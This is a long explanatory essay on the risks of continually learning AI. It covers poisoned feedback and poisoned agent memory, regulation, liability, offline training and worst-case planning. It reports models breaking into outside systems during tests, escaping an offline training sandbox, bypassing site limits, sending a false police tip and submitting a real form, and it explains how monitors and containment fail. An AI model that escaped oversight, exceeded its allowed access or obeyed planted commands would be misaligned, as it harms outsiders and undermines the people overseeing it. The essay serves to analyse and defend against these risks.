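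The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With 2,000 ratings, the model still gave the correct answer about the animal. The false claim appeared in 16% of open answers only when the researchers used 10,000 ratings and poisoned half of them. Insecure code was easier to plant and appeared in 60% of open answers at the original dose. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to teach it a new fact.

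The results also varied with the training method: a second common method had a reported effect of only 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open answers, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the two methods as comparable. They didn't test any company's real feedback system, where filters and account limits might remove many hostile ratings. The experiments are good evidence that ratings can change what a model treats as true, but not that one person could do this to ChatGPT.

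### Poisoned memory

Anyone whose messages an assistant reads can influence its stored memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) simulated an office assistant that handles email and calendar invitations. The attacker could send messages but had no access to the assistant or its memory. The researchers combined five memory designs with four models and ran each of 16 attack scenarios five times. Every assistant began with memories of an ordinary working week.

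The assistants stored the attacker's material about 98% of the time and later acted on it about 60% of the time, for example by sending a message to the wrong address. The design that did best treated its memories as examples of past work rather than as facts, but it still acted on the false material in 28% to 63% of tests, depending on the model. Torres and colleagues report that screening memories both before storing and before using them greatly reduced the attack's success, with little loss of usefulness.

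A smaller experiment found that legitimate memories gave much more protection. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent that searches hospital records confuse two patients. With an empty memory, the attack worked 62% of the time on one model and 52.94% on another. With six legitimate memories added, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. But the experiment used only one pair of patients, and the assistants in the larger study remained vulnerable despite having a week of legitimate memories, so such memories are not a dependable defence.

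Having assistants remember less would reduce the risk but make them less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that readily storing and retrieving material helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

### How regulators approve changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices use a predetermined change control plan to get some future changes approved along with the device. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the agency to approve these plans, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices two years later.

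Take a program that flags suspected pneumonia on chest X-rays, whose manufacturer expects hospitals to buy a new brand of scanner. The process would go roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer describes each planned change, here retraining on images from the new scanner. It states whether staff or software will make the change and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. It writes a protocol that covers the new data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way it will release the update and inform users.
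3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, including how several changes might interact. A program that improves on the new scanner might get worse on the old one.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the application for the device.
5. After approval, the manufacturer follows the protocol. If the retrained program passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. If it fails, the manufacturer keeps the old version.
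6. For a significant change outside the plan, such as looking for lung cancer as well, the manufacturer generally has to apply again.

The plan requires people to decide in advance what the device may learn. A person doesn't have to approve each update, since the guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, which include those used in listed areas such as hiring and those that serve as safety components of regulated products. Under Article 43, a system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider specified and documented them at the first assessment. For most of the listed uses, providers carry out the assessment themselves, so there is less independent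 scrutiny than at the FDA.

Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate feedback loops, or reduce them as far as possible. In a feedback loop, a system's biased output affects the data it learns from later. For instance, a hiring system that rejects everyone from one college gets no data on how those applicants would have performed. The article also requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It sets no numerical standard, so developers have to judge how much protection is enough.

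Neither article is binding yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### Could such a plan work for a chatbot?

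A change control plan works for the X-ray program because it does one task and doctors can check its answers. The manufacturer can list the changes it expects and set a pass mark for each. People use a general chatbot for tax questions, code, medical worries and companionship, and an update meant to improve one of these may affect the others. The GPT-4o update that made the chatbot flatter users would have passed under a plan based on OpenAI's automated tests.

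A chatbot's developer could still write an update plan that specifies which data may be used, how far any safety score may fall and who can halt a release. The plan could also properly cover narrow parts of the product. Cursor's Tab, for example, does one task and has a measurable accept rate, which makes it closer to the X-ray program than to ChatGPT. For the whole chatbot, the plan would make updates more orderly but wouldn't show that each new version was safe.

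The law doesn't currently require this. A general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk under the AI Act, so Articles 15 and 43 would not normally cover it. A company that adapts one to screen job applicants would bring it under the high-risk rules and take on the provider's duties for that system.

The Act has separate rules for the most capable general models, which it identifies partly by the amount of computing used to train them. The column in Mint warns that a small model could stay below a computing threshold while learning to become far more capable than its size suggested. That is possible in principle, but the column's main evidence is SEAL's puzzle result, which came from eight selected puzzles.

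### Who is liable for what a system learns later?

The same column, by a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, proposes dividing liability as the law does for electricity. A power company is responsible for the supply up to the customer's meter, and the customer for the wiring and appliances beyond it. Developers of models that keep learning would have to build safeguards that survive further training. After that, whoever deploys the model would be strictly liable for any harm, even if they had taken every precaution.

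This seems reasonable for a law firm that trains its own copy of a model on its own files, because the firm chooses what the model learns. It fits less well when a developer combines feedback from thousands of customers into one model. A Cursor customer can't see or control what other customers have taught Composer, so there is no clear line between the developer's part and the customer's.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive leaves more of the responsibility with the manufacturer. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale, but it can't use this defence when the defect comes from software or updates within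 its control.

The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. An investor who lost money because poisoned ratings had taught a chatbot false market news would need another legal basis for a claim. If the harm is covered, a manufacturer owes the victim just as much when a third party, such as an attacker, helped cause it. The victim would still have to show that the product was defective, and courts have yet to decide how much protection people are entitled to expect against data poisoning.

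## Should models be connected to the live internet while they train?

Live internet access gives a model realistic practice, but it also lets the model affect other people's websites before its developer knows how it will behave. In 2026 OpenAI ended live access for its most capable models, and it now trains them on a stored copy of the web. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ended live access for the internal tests it runs on its own models. These rules protect outsiders but do little to keep harmful web text from influencing the models.

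### Why developers allowed live access

AI companies sell agents that use the web for their customers. OpenAI's Dots, for example, browse sites and use apps, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. A model can learn what a fare looks like from a stored airline page, but it learns to book a flight by filling in forms, waiting for pages to load and coping when the cheapest seat sells out. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI accepts that internet access is useful for teaching browsing and other web skills. Real sites also cost the developer nothing to build and are far more varied than imitations.

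In pretraining, a model reads stored copies of websites, which can't affect the sites themselves. An agent that trains on a live site sends requests to someone else's computer. It may submit a form, post a message or change a record, and restoring the model's earlier weights won't undo those actions.

An agent trained on the live internet acts there while training is still shaping its behaviour, and trial and error only works if the agent tries some actions that turn out badly. Suppose an agent makes a million attempts at tasks with web forms and wrongly submits a form in one out of every 10,000. Real organisations would receive 100 false forms, even though a failure rate of 0.01% would look excellent in a test report.

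Training can also reward the wrong action. If a model bypasses a paywall to answer a question, a scoring rule that checks only the answer will reinforce the bypass. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic has been removing or fixing training environments that rewarded models for working around limits on their tools. An evaluation on live sites can harm outsiders just as much, but it doesn't normally change the model's weights, so the model doesn't learn to repeat the behavior.

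### From the Hugging Face incident to the October rules

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did so during a test of their hacking skills, not during training. OpenAI ran them without their usual safety guardrails because it expected the closed test environment to contain them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

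OpenAI paused every frontier-model run in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. It also stopped trial-and-error training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. On that date, many runs involving its next major model, Astra, were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems.

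Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests, the earliest in April. These models lacked the monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products, but they had been through safety training, which evidently wasn't enough. During the pause, the company built a program that watches each test for attempts to break out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the program blocks an attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

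On 9 October Anthropic extended its ban on live internet access to all internal evaluations. A broader review had found further incidents outside the cyber tests, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. One Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Another submitted a real government form after losing access to the practice copy. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal. The police had flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to their crime centre. But Anthropic took two months to find and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

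Anthropic's restriction on internet access applies to tests. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* describes it more loosely, as applying to Anthropic's newest models, which could suggest that Claude now trains offline too. On training, The Tribune reports only that Anthropic is repairing the faulty environments and reviewing more records.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it would train frontier models without internet access, which it had already started doing. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, OpenAI describes removing live access and building a cached web over several months. On 20 September, a model in training got from this offline system to the live internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026),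 a Greek report, presents the offline approach as partly a result of later security tests. By OpenAI's account, however, the offline web already existed when the model got out of it, so the tests helped strengthen the approach but didn't start it.

OpenAI repeated the rule on 18 November and explained how it fits with the company's other safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training because it is less certain then that a model will behave as intended. Once employees start using a model for practical work, they can give it wider access to the internet and to the company's messages and code, according to a Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's models therefore still reach the live web, but only after a safety review.

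### What a cached web can and can't teach

*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes OpenAI describing its substitute for the live internet as "a vast set of indexed and cached web content". Models can search this content much as they would use a search engine. Agents still have browsers, tools for operating a computer and places to run code, but Engadget reports that they can communicate only with authorised agents.

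OpenAI also uses simulated internet environments, according to The New Indian Express. A simulated shop can take an order, run out of stock or issue a refund, while a stored copy of a shop's website can show prices but can't process orders. A developer could ask an agent to compare printers on three stored shop pages and then buy the cheapest from a simulated shop. If the agent ordered 40 printers by mistake, it would lose points, but no real shop would have to cancel the order.

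ChatGPT's optional search of stored pages shows some likely limits of training on a stored web. OpenAI warns that the feature may fail to open a page that isn't in the store, and that it suits stable research better than work that needs up-to-the-minute information. The training system is separate and may store many more pages, but no stored copy can include information published after it was made, such as new prices. An agent trained only on stored pages would also get little practice with sites that change while it is using them. A simulation can include such changes, but only the ones its designers think of.

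Training in a simulation may also teach bad habits. Cursor's developers think models get away with cheating more easily in a simulation than among real users. An agent that has submitted thousands of fake forms might also treat a real one as another exercise. The false police tip is a possible example, since Anthropic thought from the record that Claude seemed to be making up sample content, not trying to deceive anyone. Developers can discourage this by marking an unauthorised submission as a failure even when the form is fake.

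OpenAI says that live access isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation", so some tests may still need it. UNN, relaying TechCrunch, notes that nobody yet knows how well the cached web works compared with unrestricted use of the live one. The obvious experiment would be to train one copy of a model with the cached web and another with the live web, and give both the same tasks on real websites. OpenAI's rule forbids training on the live web, so the company would have to compare its new models with older ones that had live access, and those differ in many other ways.

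### Stored pages can still be poisoned

A cached copy of the web still contains any false claims and hidden commands that were on the original pages. The experiments on poisoned documents also used stored text, so training offline does not protect against that kind of attack.

Isolation limits what a hidden command can achieve during training. If a stored page tells an agent to send a user's address book to a stranger, the agent has no connection to send it through. But the agent may still try, and unless the scoring rule counts the attempt as a failure, the agent may keep the habit of obeying such commands, which would become dangerous once it had a live connection and a real address book.

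Developers can inspect a fixed copy of the internet before a model uses it, which is a clear advantage over live access. A live page may change between the inspection and the model's visit, and its owner can show different versions to different visitors. Stored pages stay the same, so if a model develops a strange preference for one brand of printer, its developers can look up the pages it read, remove the suspicious ones and repeat the training.

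Still, inspecting a collection this large has the same limits as filtering any other training data. The copy also gets out of date, and each refresh adds pages that nobody has checked. Refreshing less often would leave more time for checks but make the practice less realistic.

### The burden on researchers

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who called isolation a huge overhead, seems to have meant air-gapping, or physically separating computers from the internet, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. UNN reports that he told Fortune research teams would essentially have to work inside the data centres, "in Iowa or somewhere around the world". OpenAI instead limits what each model may do and puts network barriers around the whole cluster. These barriers don't in themselves require researchers to work on site, so Adler's objection is much stronger against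 an air gap than against what OpenAI has done.

Keeping some network connections protects less than an air gap. Business Standard reports that after the July incident, OpenAI kept connections for services such as logging and checking users' identities. OpenAI then had its own agents test the system, and they found weaknesses in almost every one of these services. OpenAI says it has since fixed the weaknesses and tightened its network, and that the agents found no easy way out that its monitors would have missed. An air gap would remove most of these connections, but it would have the drawback Adler describes.

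An anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained on X in September that nearly every post they wrote drew five to ten comments asking why the company couldn't simply disconnect its models or secure its sandbox. The engineer replied that training runs need many tools and other resources, and that thousands of researchers are constantly building and changing the environments. This explains well why isolation takes a lot of work and why mistakes are likely. It is a weaker argument for keeping live access, because the engineer also thought the problem could be solved and OpenAI announced an offline system the following month.

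### Could monitoring replace isolation?

A developer might avoid much of this work by leaving models online and watching them closely. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the run unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. By November, the company could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家.

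An agent can submit a form in less time than that. Such monitoring can keep an incident short, but it can't reliably prevent the first harmful action. Anthropic's program could, because it blocks actions before they take effect, but only if it identifies them as harmful. The Tribune reports that when Anthropic tested its blocking tools on the newly reported incidents, the tools stopped all of them. Passing that test is a reasonable minimum, but it is weak evidence about new kinds of incident, because Anthropic already knew what the tools had to catch.

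Monitoring also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI estimated that it needs about 20% as much as the model activity it covers, or roughly one extra processor for every five running a model, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. A developer with models on the live internet would need at least as much monitoring, so keeping them offline doesn't add to this requirement. OpenAI uses both sandboxes and monitoring, and said in November that the Hugging Face incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone.

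### The cost of acting alone

OpenAI wrote in August that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that, in an essay on 30 November, OpenAI added that the September pause had hurt it competitively and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Anthropic's October rule only partly reduces this problem, because a rival that tests its models offline may still train them on live sites. US officials have made a similar argument about countries, claiming that any slowdown would help adversaries such as China, as Common Dreams reports in an article critical of that view.

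OpenAI proposes shared standards to keep cautious companies from falling behind. That competitive disadvantage is a good reason to want a common rule, but it doesn't show that live training is acceptable. A company that trains on real websites gets all the benefit of the practice, while part of the harm falls on site owners who never agreed to take part. The Philadelphia police gained nothing from Claude's exercise and had to deal with the false tip. Adler was unsure whether the benefits justify the harm, and the answer depends heavily on whether the company counts harm to people like these.

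The answer also depends on how much worse offline training is. If agents trained on the cached web make more mistakes on real sites, isolation delays some of the harm instead of preventing it. OpenAI's staged approach should limit this because employees use a model before the public does, but those employees will then be the ones who discover what it failed to learn offline.

### When could live access return?

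OpenAI says it will keep frontier training offline until improvements in its safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget points out that the company didn't say what those improvements would be. OpenAI based the decision on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure, but set no threshold for any of them. It can't do much about infrastructure security by itself, even though it has contributed fixes to open-source software, because other people run most of the internet's servers.

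OpenAI has set a firmer requirement for isolation: it must always be able to keep a frontier model from gaining unauthorised access to the live internet. UNN reports this as a claim that the company already can. The requirement specifies what the barriers must achieve while models are offline, but not when a model would be safe enough to go online. Anthropic has a similarly loose condition for its evaluations, which will stay restricted until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

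A more specific condition might state how many attempts at misbehaviour the safeguards have to stop, on tasks the developer hasn't seen, and who checks the result. OpenAI already has part of the process for this. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence that the work is safe enough, before frontier training can go ahead. That evidence now includes large-scale red teaming. OpenAI could publish a similar safety case for live internet access, with the pass mark set before anyone runs the tests.

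## Why plan for the worst case before learning begins?

People who favor planning first argue that strangers predictably abuse systems that learn in public, that an attacker needs only one opening, that some of what a system learns is hard to remove later, and that the people harmed never agreed to take part. These are good reasons to prepare for types of attack, but they don't show that developers must predict each attack exactly. How much preparation is worthwhile depends largely on how much of the damage a developer could undo afterwards.

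### Who holds this view

The strongest version of the position is that, before training starts, developers should work out the most harmful use a capable outsider could plausibly make of each learning route, without trying to imagine every possible disaster. They should then keep each route closed until they have some way to prevent that use or limit the damage.

Some of Tay's critics took roughly this view within days of its launch. In *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, Scherer (2016) wrote that the result should surprise nobody familiar with social media, and he expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from "corruption" by users. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) makes the fullest case. It argues that developers of "learning software", meaning any program that changes itself in response to its interactions, owe the public more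 care than makers of ordinary software do. The paper calls it reckless to have released Tay without a clear sense of how it might develop.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), by 26 authors from universities, OpenAI and several other organisations, covers misuse more widely. It asks AI researchers to let possible misuse influence their choice of work, and to contact the relevant people when they can foresee harmful applications. It lists data poisoning among the unresolved weaknesses of AI systems and recommends extensive red teaming. But most of the report is about other dangers, such as armed drones and forged videos, and it doesn't say that training must wait for a worst-case analysis.

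In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that developers do most of their risk work before the final training run. Some protections, such as strong containment, take a long time to build, and a company about to release a product is under commercial pressure to accept weaker ones. They also point out that an AI system can cause harm while it is still in training, whereas an aircraft becomes dangerous only once it flies. The OpenAI model that got from an offline training system to the live internet in September 2026 is an example of how such harm could start.

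### Earlier bots that people had abused

The argument from foreseeability is that people had already abused similar systems, and a developer who looked into those cases could have taken precautions. If both claims are true, Microsoft can't excuse Tay by saying that nobody saw the attack coming.

A Washington Post article republished by NDTV describes three earlier cases. The closest is Bot or Not?, a game that Anthony Garvan released in 2014. Players chatted with a random partner and guessed whether it was a person or a bot, and the bot reused phrases from earlier conversations. After the game became popular on Reddit, Garvan typed "Hi!" to the bot and it answered with a racial slur. A few players had worked out how it learned and sent it many racist messages.

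Coca-Cola's bot had a different fault, and it did not learn from the tweets it received. In 2015 the company's campaign automatically turned unkind tweets into cheerful pictures made of text. The news site Gawker set up an account that tweeted passages from *Mein Kampf* with the campaign's hashtag, and Coca-Cola's account republished several of them. The third case involved learning but no abuse. Around 2011 an IBM researcher gave the Watson system all of Urban Dictionary, an online slang dictionary, and Watson began to swear.

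Bot or Not? was the only precedent in which hostile users corrupted a learning system. But Coca-Cola's bot may be the better precedent for most of Tay's offensive tweets, because users probably dictated those with the repeat command. Miller and colleagues present Tay as an example of how unpredictable learning software is, but the repeat command was a fixed feature that a tester could have tried before the launch. Tay's failure was therefore easier to foresee than they suggest, but it is also weaker evidence that learning was the problem.

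Tay's critics also had the advantage of hindsight. Before the launch, Microsoft had nearly two years of experience with XiaoIce, which millions of people used. Miller and colleagues reply that they had published warnings about learning systems in 2008 and 2011, well before Tay. That fairly answers the charge of hindsight, but the warnings applied to learning systems in general, including XiaoIce, so Microsoft couldn't have used them to predict which of the two would fail within a day.

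The better evidence against Microsoft is that some precautions were easy to take. Azeem Azhar, an AI expert quoted by Fortune, said the company could have blocked a list of terms, narrowed the range of replies or had people moderate Tay for the first few days, even if this slowed it down. Rob Dubbin, who made a Twitter bot called Olivia Taters, deleted its offensive tweets by hand. According to Boing Boing (2016), he thought this was possible only on a small scale and was shocked at how much Tay posted.

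Dubbin is right in the case of a hobbyist, but Microsoft had more options. Tay posted about 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or about 100 a minute. If a moderator needed five seconds to check each one, nine people working at once could have reviewed every tweet before it appeared. The company could also have made Tay post less often.

Kristian Hammond, the computer scientist who doubted that Tay had learned anything, objected in MIT Technology Review that none of the proposed fixes would address the root of the problem, Tay's lack of understanding. That is true, but a moderator can stop a bot from praising Hitler in public without making it understand what it says.

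### One opening is enough

A developer has to protect every way into a system because an attacker needs only one. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), for example, Peter Lee said that Tay's team had prepared for many types of abuse but overlooked one specific attack.

Small gaps add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has 100 possible weaknesses and its developer has a 99% chance of fixing each one. The chance of fixing all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one probably remains. If the chance of fixing each one rises to 99.9%, the chance of fixing all of them rises to about 90%.

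Filters can fail even when nobody attacks. In the interview, which Boing Boing excerpted from the news site Motherboard, Dubbin said that he would put a filter in place and his bot would then accidentally produce something that got around it. Alex Champandard, who ran a Twitter bot that made paintings, told Popular Science in *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* that people could make most reply bots post inflammatory tweets and that the owners couldn't control it.

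However, if developers will always miss something, they will also miss something when they plan, so this argument doesn't straightforwardly favour longer planning. It is a better reason to limit the damage any single failure can do. For example, having a person approve each post protects against weaknesses that nobody has listed.

The attacker's advantage also shrinks when an attack has several steps. Someone who wants to plant a backdoor through web pages has to get enough documents into the crawl and past the filters. The backdoor then has to survive post-training, and the trigger has to reach the finished model. The developer can stop the attack by blocking any one of these steps. If four steps each succeeded half the time, independently, the attack would succeed only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). These numbers are again invented, and a patient attacker can try more than once.

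Brundage and colleagues left open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run. Attackers clearly have it against a chatbot that posts in public and repeats what it hears. When attackers poison pretraining data, the advantage depends on how many separate defences the developer has and whether the same trick gets past all of them.

### Lessons that are hard to remove

After release, an ordinary program's code stays the same until the company changes it. Its developers can usually trace an error to the code that caused it and fix it. Miller and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for learning software, which changes while people use it. Its developers may not know which part of a neural network produces a particular behaviour, let alone how to correct it quickly.

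Scherer adds that it may be hard to find out where a system learned a behaviour, because it may result from thousands of small things that many people taught the system, perhaps without meaning to. He uses this to argue that the law shouldn't place most of the blame on users. It is also a reason to act early, because a developer who can't find the source of a fault can't simply delete it.

The earlier cases don't fully support this. Garvan at least partly repaired Bot or Not? by removing the slurs and having the game gently mock players who tried to put them back. IBM's researchers removed Urban Dictionary from Watson. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o with the previous one. In each case, the developer could see the fault and knew roughly where it came from.

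Hidden backdoors can be hard to detect and remove, and some experimental ones survived full post-training. This is the best reason to plan before a system learns, not just before its release. If tests of the finished model are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, developers can't count on catching it then. The argument is strong for pretraining data but weak for stored memories and recent updates, which developers can delete or reverse.

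Before training begins, a developer can choose which sources to trust, set up a record of what the model reads and restrict what the finished agent may do without approval. The record is especially valuable because it may be impossible to reconstruct later. Planning doesn't make poisoned documents easier to recognise, however, so a developer who can't pick them out after training probably can't do so beforehand either.

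### People who never agreed to take part

Microsoft described Tay as an experiment, but Miller and colleagues argue that a proper experiment needs controlled conditions and volunteers. A university would have had to submit the project to an institutional review board, which protects people involved in research. Miller and colleagues think the board would probably have objected to Tay's unpredictable replies. Companies face little legal or public pressure to follow similar procedures.

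Their most serious example is a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which wasn't learning software. The system failed to distinguish a white tractor-trailer from the sky, and the Tesla's driver died. He had chosen to use Autopilot, but the tractor-trailer's driver had not. The people Tay insulted by name, who suffered far less harm, and the Philadelphia police officers who received Claude's false tip were in a similar position to the tractor-trailer's driver.

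Nobody could ask every Twitter user for consent, so this argument can't mean that everyone affected must agree. Ordinary cars also put pedestrians at risk without their individual agreement, and society accepts this partly because someone other than the manufacturer sets safety rules. The lack of consent is therefore a better argument for outside review than for a ban. Miller and colleagues propose something like review boards for all learning software that interacts with the public, and they say these boards would need to know what the developers don't understand about their systems.

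Planning for misuse doesn't create consent either, as the Lee Luda case shows, but developers can expose fewer people to risk. Miller and colleagues preferred the approach of Candid, a social media app whose software learned to score users' posts and blocked those that seemed too negative. The software learned from public conversation but wrote nothing for the public to read. A wrong decision affected mainly the person whose post was blocked, and Miller and colleagues suggested letting that person appeal. Candid still took a risk with free speech, but a much smaller one than a bot that could insult anybody on Twitter.

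### Types of attack and exact attacks

*Bot or Not?* gave Microsoft good reason to expect a general type of attack, in which people coordinate to make the bot say offensive things in public. But nothing in that case pointed to the exact method of typing "repeat after me" followed by a slur.

Supporters of planning mostly ask developers to prepare for general types of misuse. Miller and colleagues accept that Tay's developers may not have anticipated the particular risk, but say they should have anticipated that Tay might behave in unexpected ways. Brundage and colleagues wrote scenarios to show the range of possible misuse. They said these weren't definitive forecasts and expected people to invent others.

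The four arguments support this more modest demand. Earlier abuse can show which kinds of attack are likely. Relying on exact predictions is risky because an attacker needs only one opening and will use whichever one the developer failed to predict. The difficulty of removing a backdoor and the lack of consent are reasons to take more care, but they don't make any particular attack easier to predict.

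Miller and colleagues' version is still too vague to be much use. "The system may surprise us" is true of every learning system and gives a tester nothing to try. A threat model for Tay would have been more useful, for example that a few hundred users who could send unlimited public messages would want screenshots of the bot praising Hitler. A tester could have started on that immediately and might well have found the repeat command within an hour.

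Preparing for known risks won't reveal new ones. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long texts. A developer might test whether such a model learned dangerous biology during training but overlook that it could pick up the same knowledge from documents a user supplies. They therefore want developers to continue open-ended red teaming during training, with testers who aren't limited to a list of known risks. SoS-VO's *The Lesson of Microsoft's Tay*, which summarises a ZDNet article, similarly recommends first imagining the worst outcome, then having a red team look for something even worse, and reducing the risks before experimenting.

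### When is planning worth its cost?

Developers can't prepare for every type of attack, so they need a way to decide which ones justify the expense. A simple rule is to compare the cost of planning with the extra loss it would prevent. Let *p* be the chance of the attack and *L* the loss it would cause if nobody did anything. Let *a* be the share of that loss that planning would avert, and *b* the share that a developer without a plan would avert by responding afterwards.

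Without planning, the expected loss is *p* × *L* × (1 − *b*). With planning, it is *p* × *L* × (1 − *a*), plus the cost of the planning itself. Planning pays when its cost is less than the difference:

cost of planning < *p* × *L* × (*a* − *b*)

Suppose a company estimates a 30% chance that users will corrupt its new chatbot, causing a $10 million loss, and that planning would avert 80% of that loss. Planning would then save an expected $2.4 million, but this figure depends on how much of the damage the company could otherwise repair later.

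| Share of the loss a later response would avert (*b*) | Extra share that planning averts (*a* − *b*) | Most that planning should cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | $2.4 million |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | $1.5 million |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | $0.3 million |
| 0.8 | 0 | Nothing |

The attack is equally likely and equally harmful in every row, and the rows differ only in how reversible the damage is. If the company can delete the bad lessons within minutes and few people see the results, *b* is high and planning adds little. If the lesson is a backdoor that nobody can find, or an agent has already sent out private files, *b* is close to zero and the company should be willing to spend far more on planning. A pretraining crawl and an assistant's deletable notes therefore need different amounts of planning, even when the same person might attack both.

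In the rule, *a* is the share of the loss that a company with a plan would avert, including through its later response. If planning alone stopped 80% of the loss and the response then averted 70% of the remainder, *a* would be 0.94, and the company could justify spending $0.72 million rather than $0.3 million. Reversibility would still matter, because the figure would rise to $1.68 million if the response could avert only 30%.

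### Where the rule breaks down

Nobody knows *p* for many of the attacks that matter most. For backdoors, there is no record of real attacks from which to estimate how often someone will successfully plant one in a commercial model. With *b* at 0.3, lowering *p* from 30% to 1% cuts the justified spending from $1.5 million to $50,000. A company that would rather not pay can choose a low *p*, and outsiders will have trouble proving it wrong.

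Uncertainty about the probability of an attack is a bigger problem when the possible loss is extreme. If an attack might cause $1 trillion of damage and planning would avert half of it, a one-in-10,000 chance of the attack justifies spending $50 million on planning, while a one-in-ten-million chance justifies $50,000. No one has evidence that can distinguish between these probabilities. The company might also go bankrupt long before paying for $1 trillion of damage, so it may consider a much smaller loss than everyone else would suffer.

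Campos and colleagues suggest setting a limit on risk instead of weighing each precaution against its cost. US aviation rules, for example, require catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Because the severity of AI harms is often hard to quantify, they suggest describing a harmful event in words and capping its probability. Their example limit is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

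The developer would then turn this limit into pairs of conditions, each matching a test result with the safeguards it requires. In a fictional example, a developer may keep a model that scores 60% on a test of hacking skills only under a specified level of security, which is meant to hold the yearly chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1%. If the developer can't provide that security, it has to stop development until it can. This prevents a company from weighing a disaster against the money it would save by planning less, but the company still needs to estimate probabilities. Campos and colleagues admit that connecting a test score to a level of risk is still difficult.

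Some harms also can't be sensibly measured in money. A company can estimate the sales it would lose after a scandal, but that figure doesn't measure what it was like for Scatter Lab's customers to learn that strangers were reading their messages to partners and friends. Even a good estimate wouldn't show who bears the loss. The company saves money when it skips the planning, while other people may suffer most of the harm, so a decision that satisfies the rule can still be unfair to them. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the acceptable level of risk through a democratic process, and that until then developers should state their own limits openly and consult the public about them.

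## Is planning for the worst case overcautious?

It would be overcautious to make developers rule out every disaster before letting a system learn, but few supporters of worst-case planning ask for that. Critics often treat three claims as one: that nobody can predict misuse in enough detail, that planning costs more than it saves, and that worst cases are a poor guide to policy. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others. Testing before release misses a lot, but this is mainly a reason to release systems in small, monitored steps, which also takes planning.

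### Can developers predict misuse?

Peter Lee of Microsoft argued in his apology for Tay that the company couldn't fully predict how people would misuse a system without learning from mistakes. Developers therefore had to "iterate with many people and often in public forums", he wrote in the passage, which is reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Tay is an awkward example, since a tester could have tried the repeat command before the launch, but Lee may still be right that prediction has limits.

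OpenAI has defended a similar view since 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 over about nine months in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. Larger models tended to write more coherently, so OpenAI worried more about their misuse. Releasing the smaller ones first gave it time to study the risks, according to a paper quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI said that malicious use of the second-largest model, or a discovery by one of its research partners, could still change its plan to release the largest.

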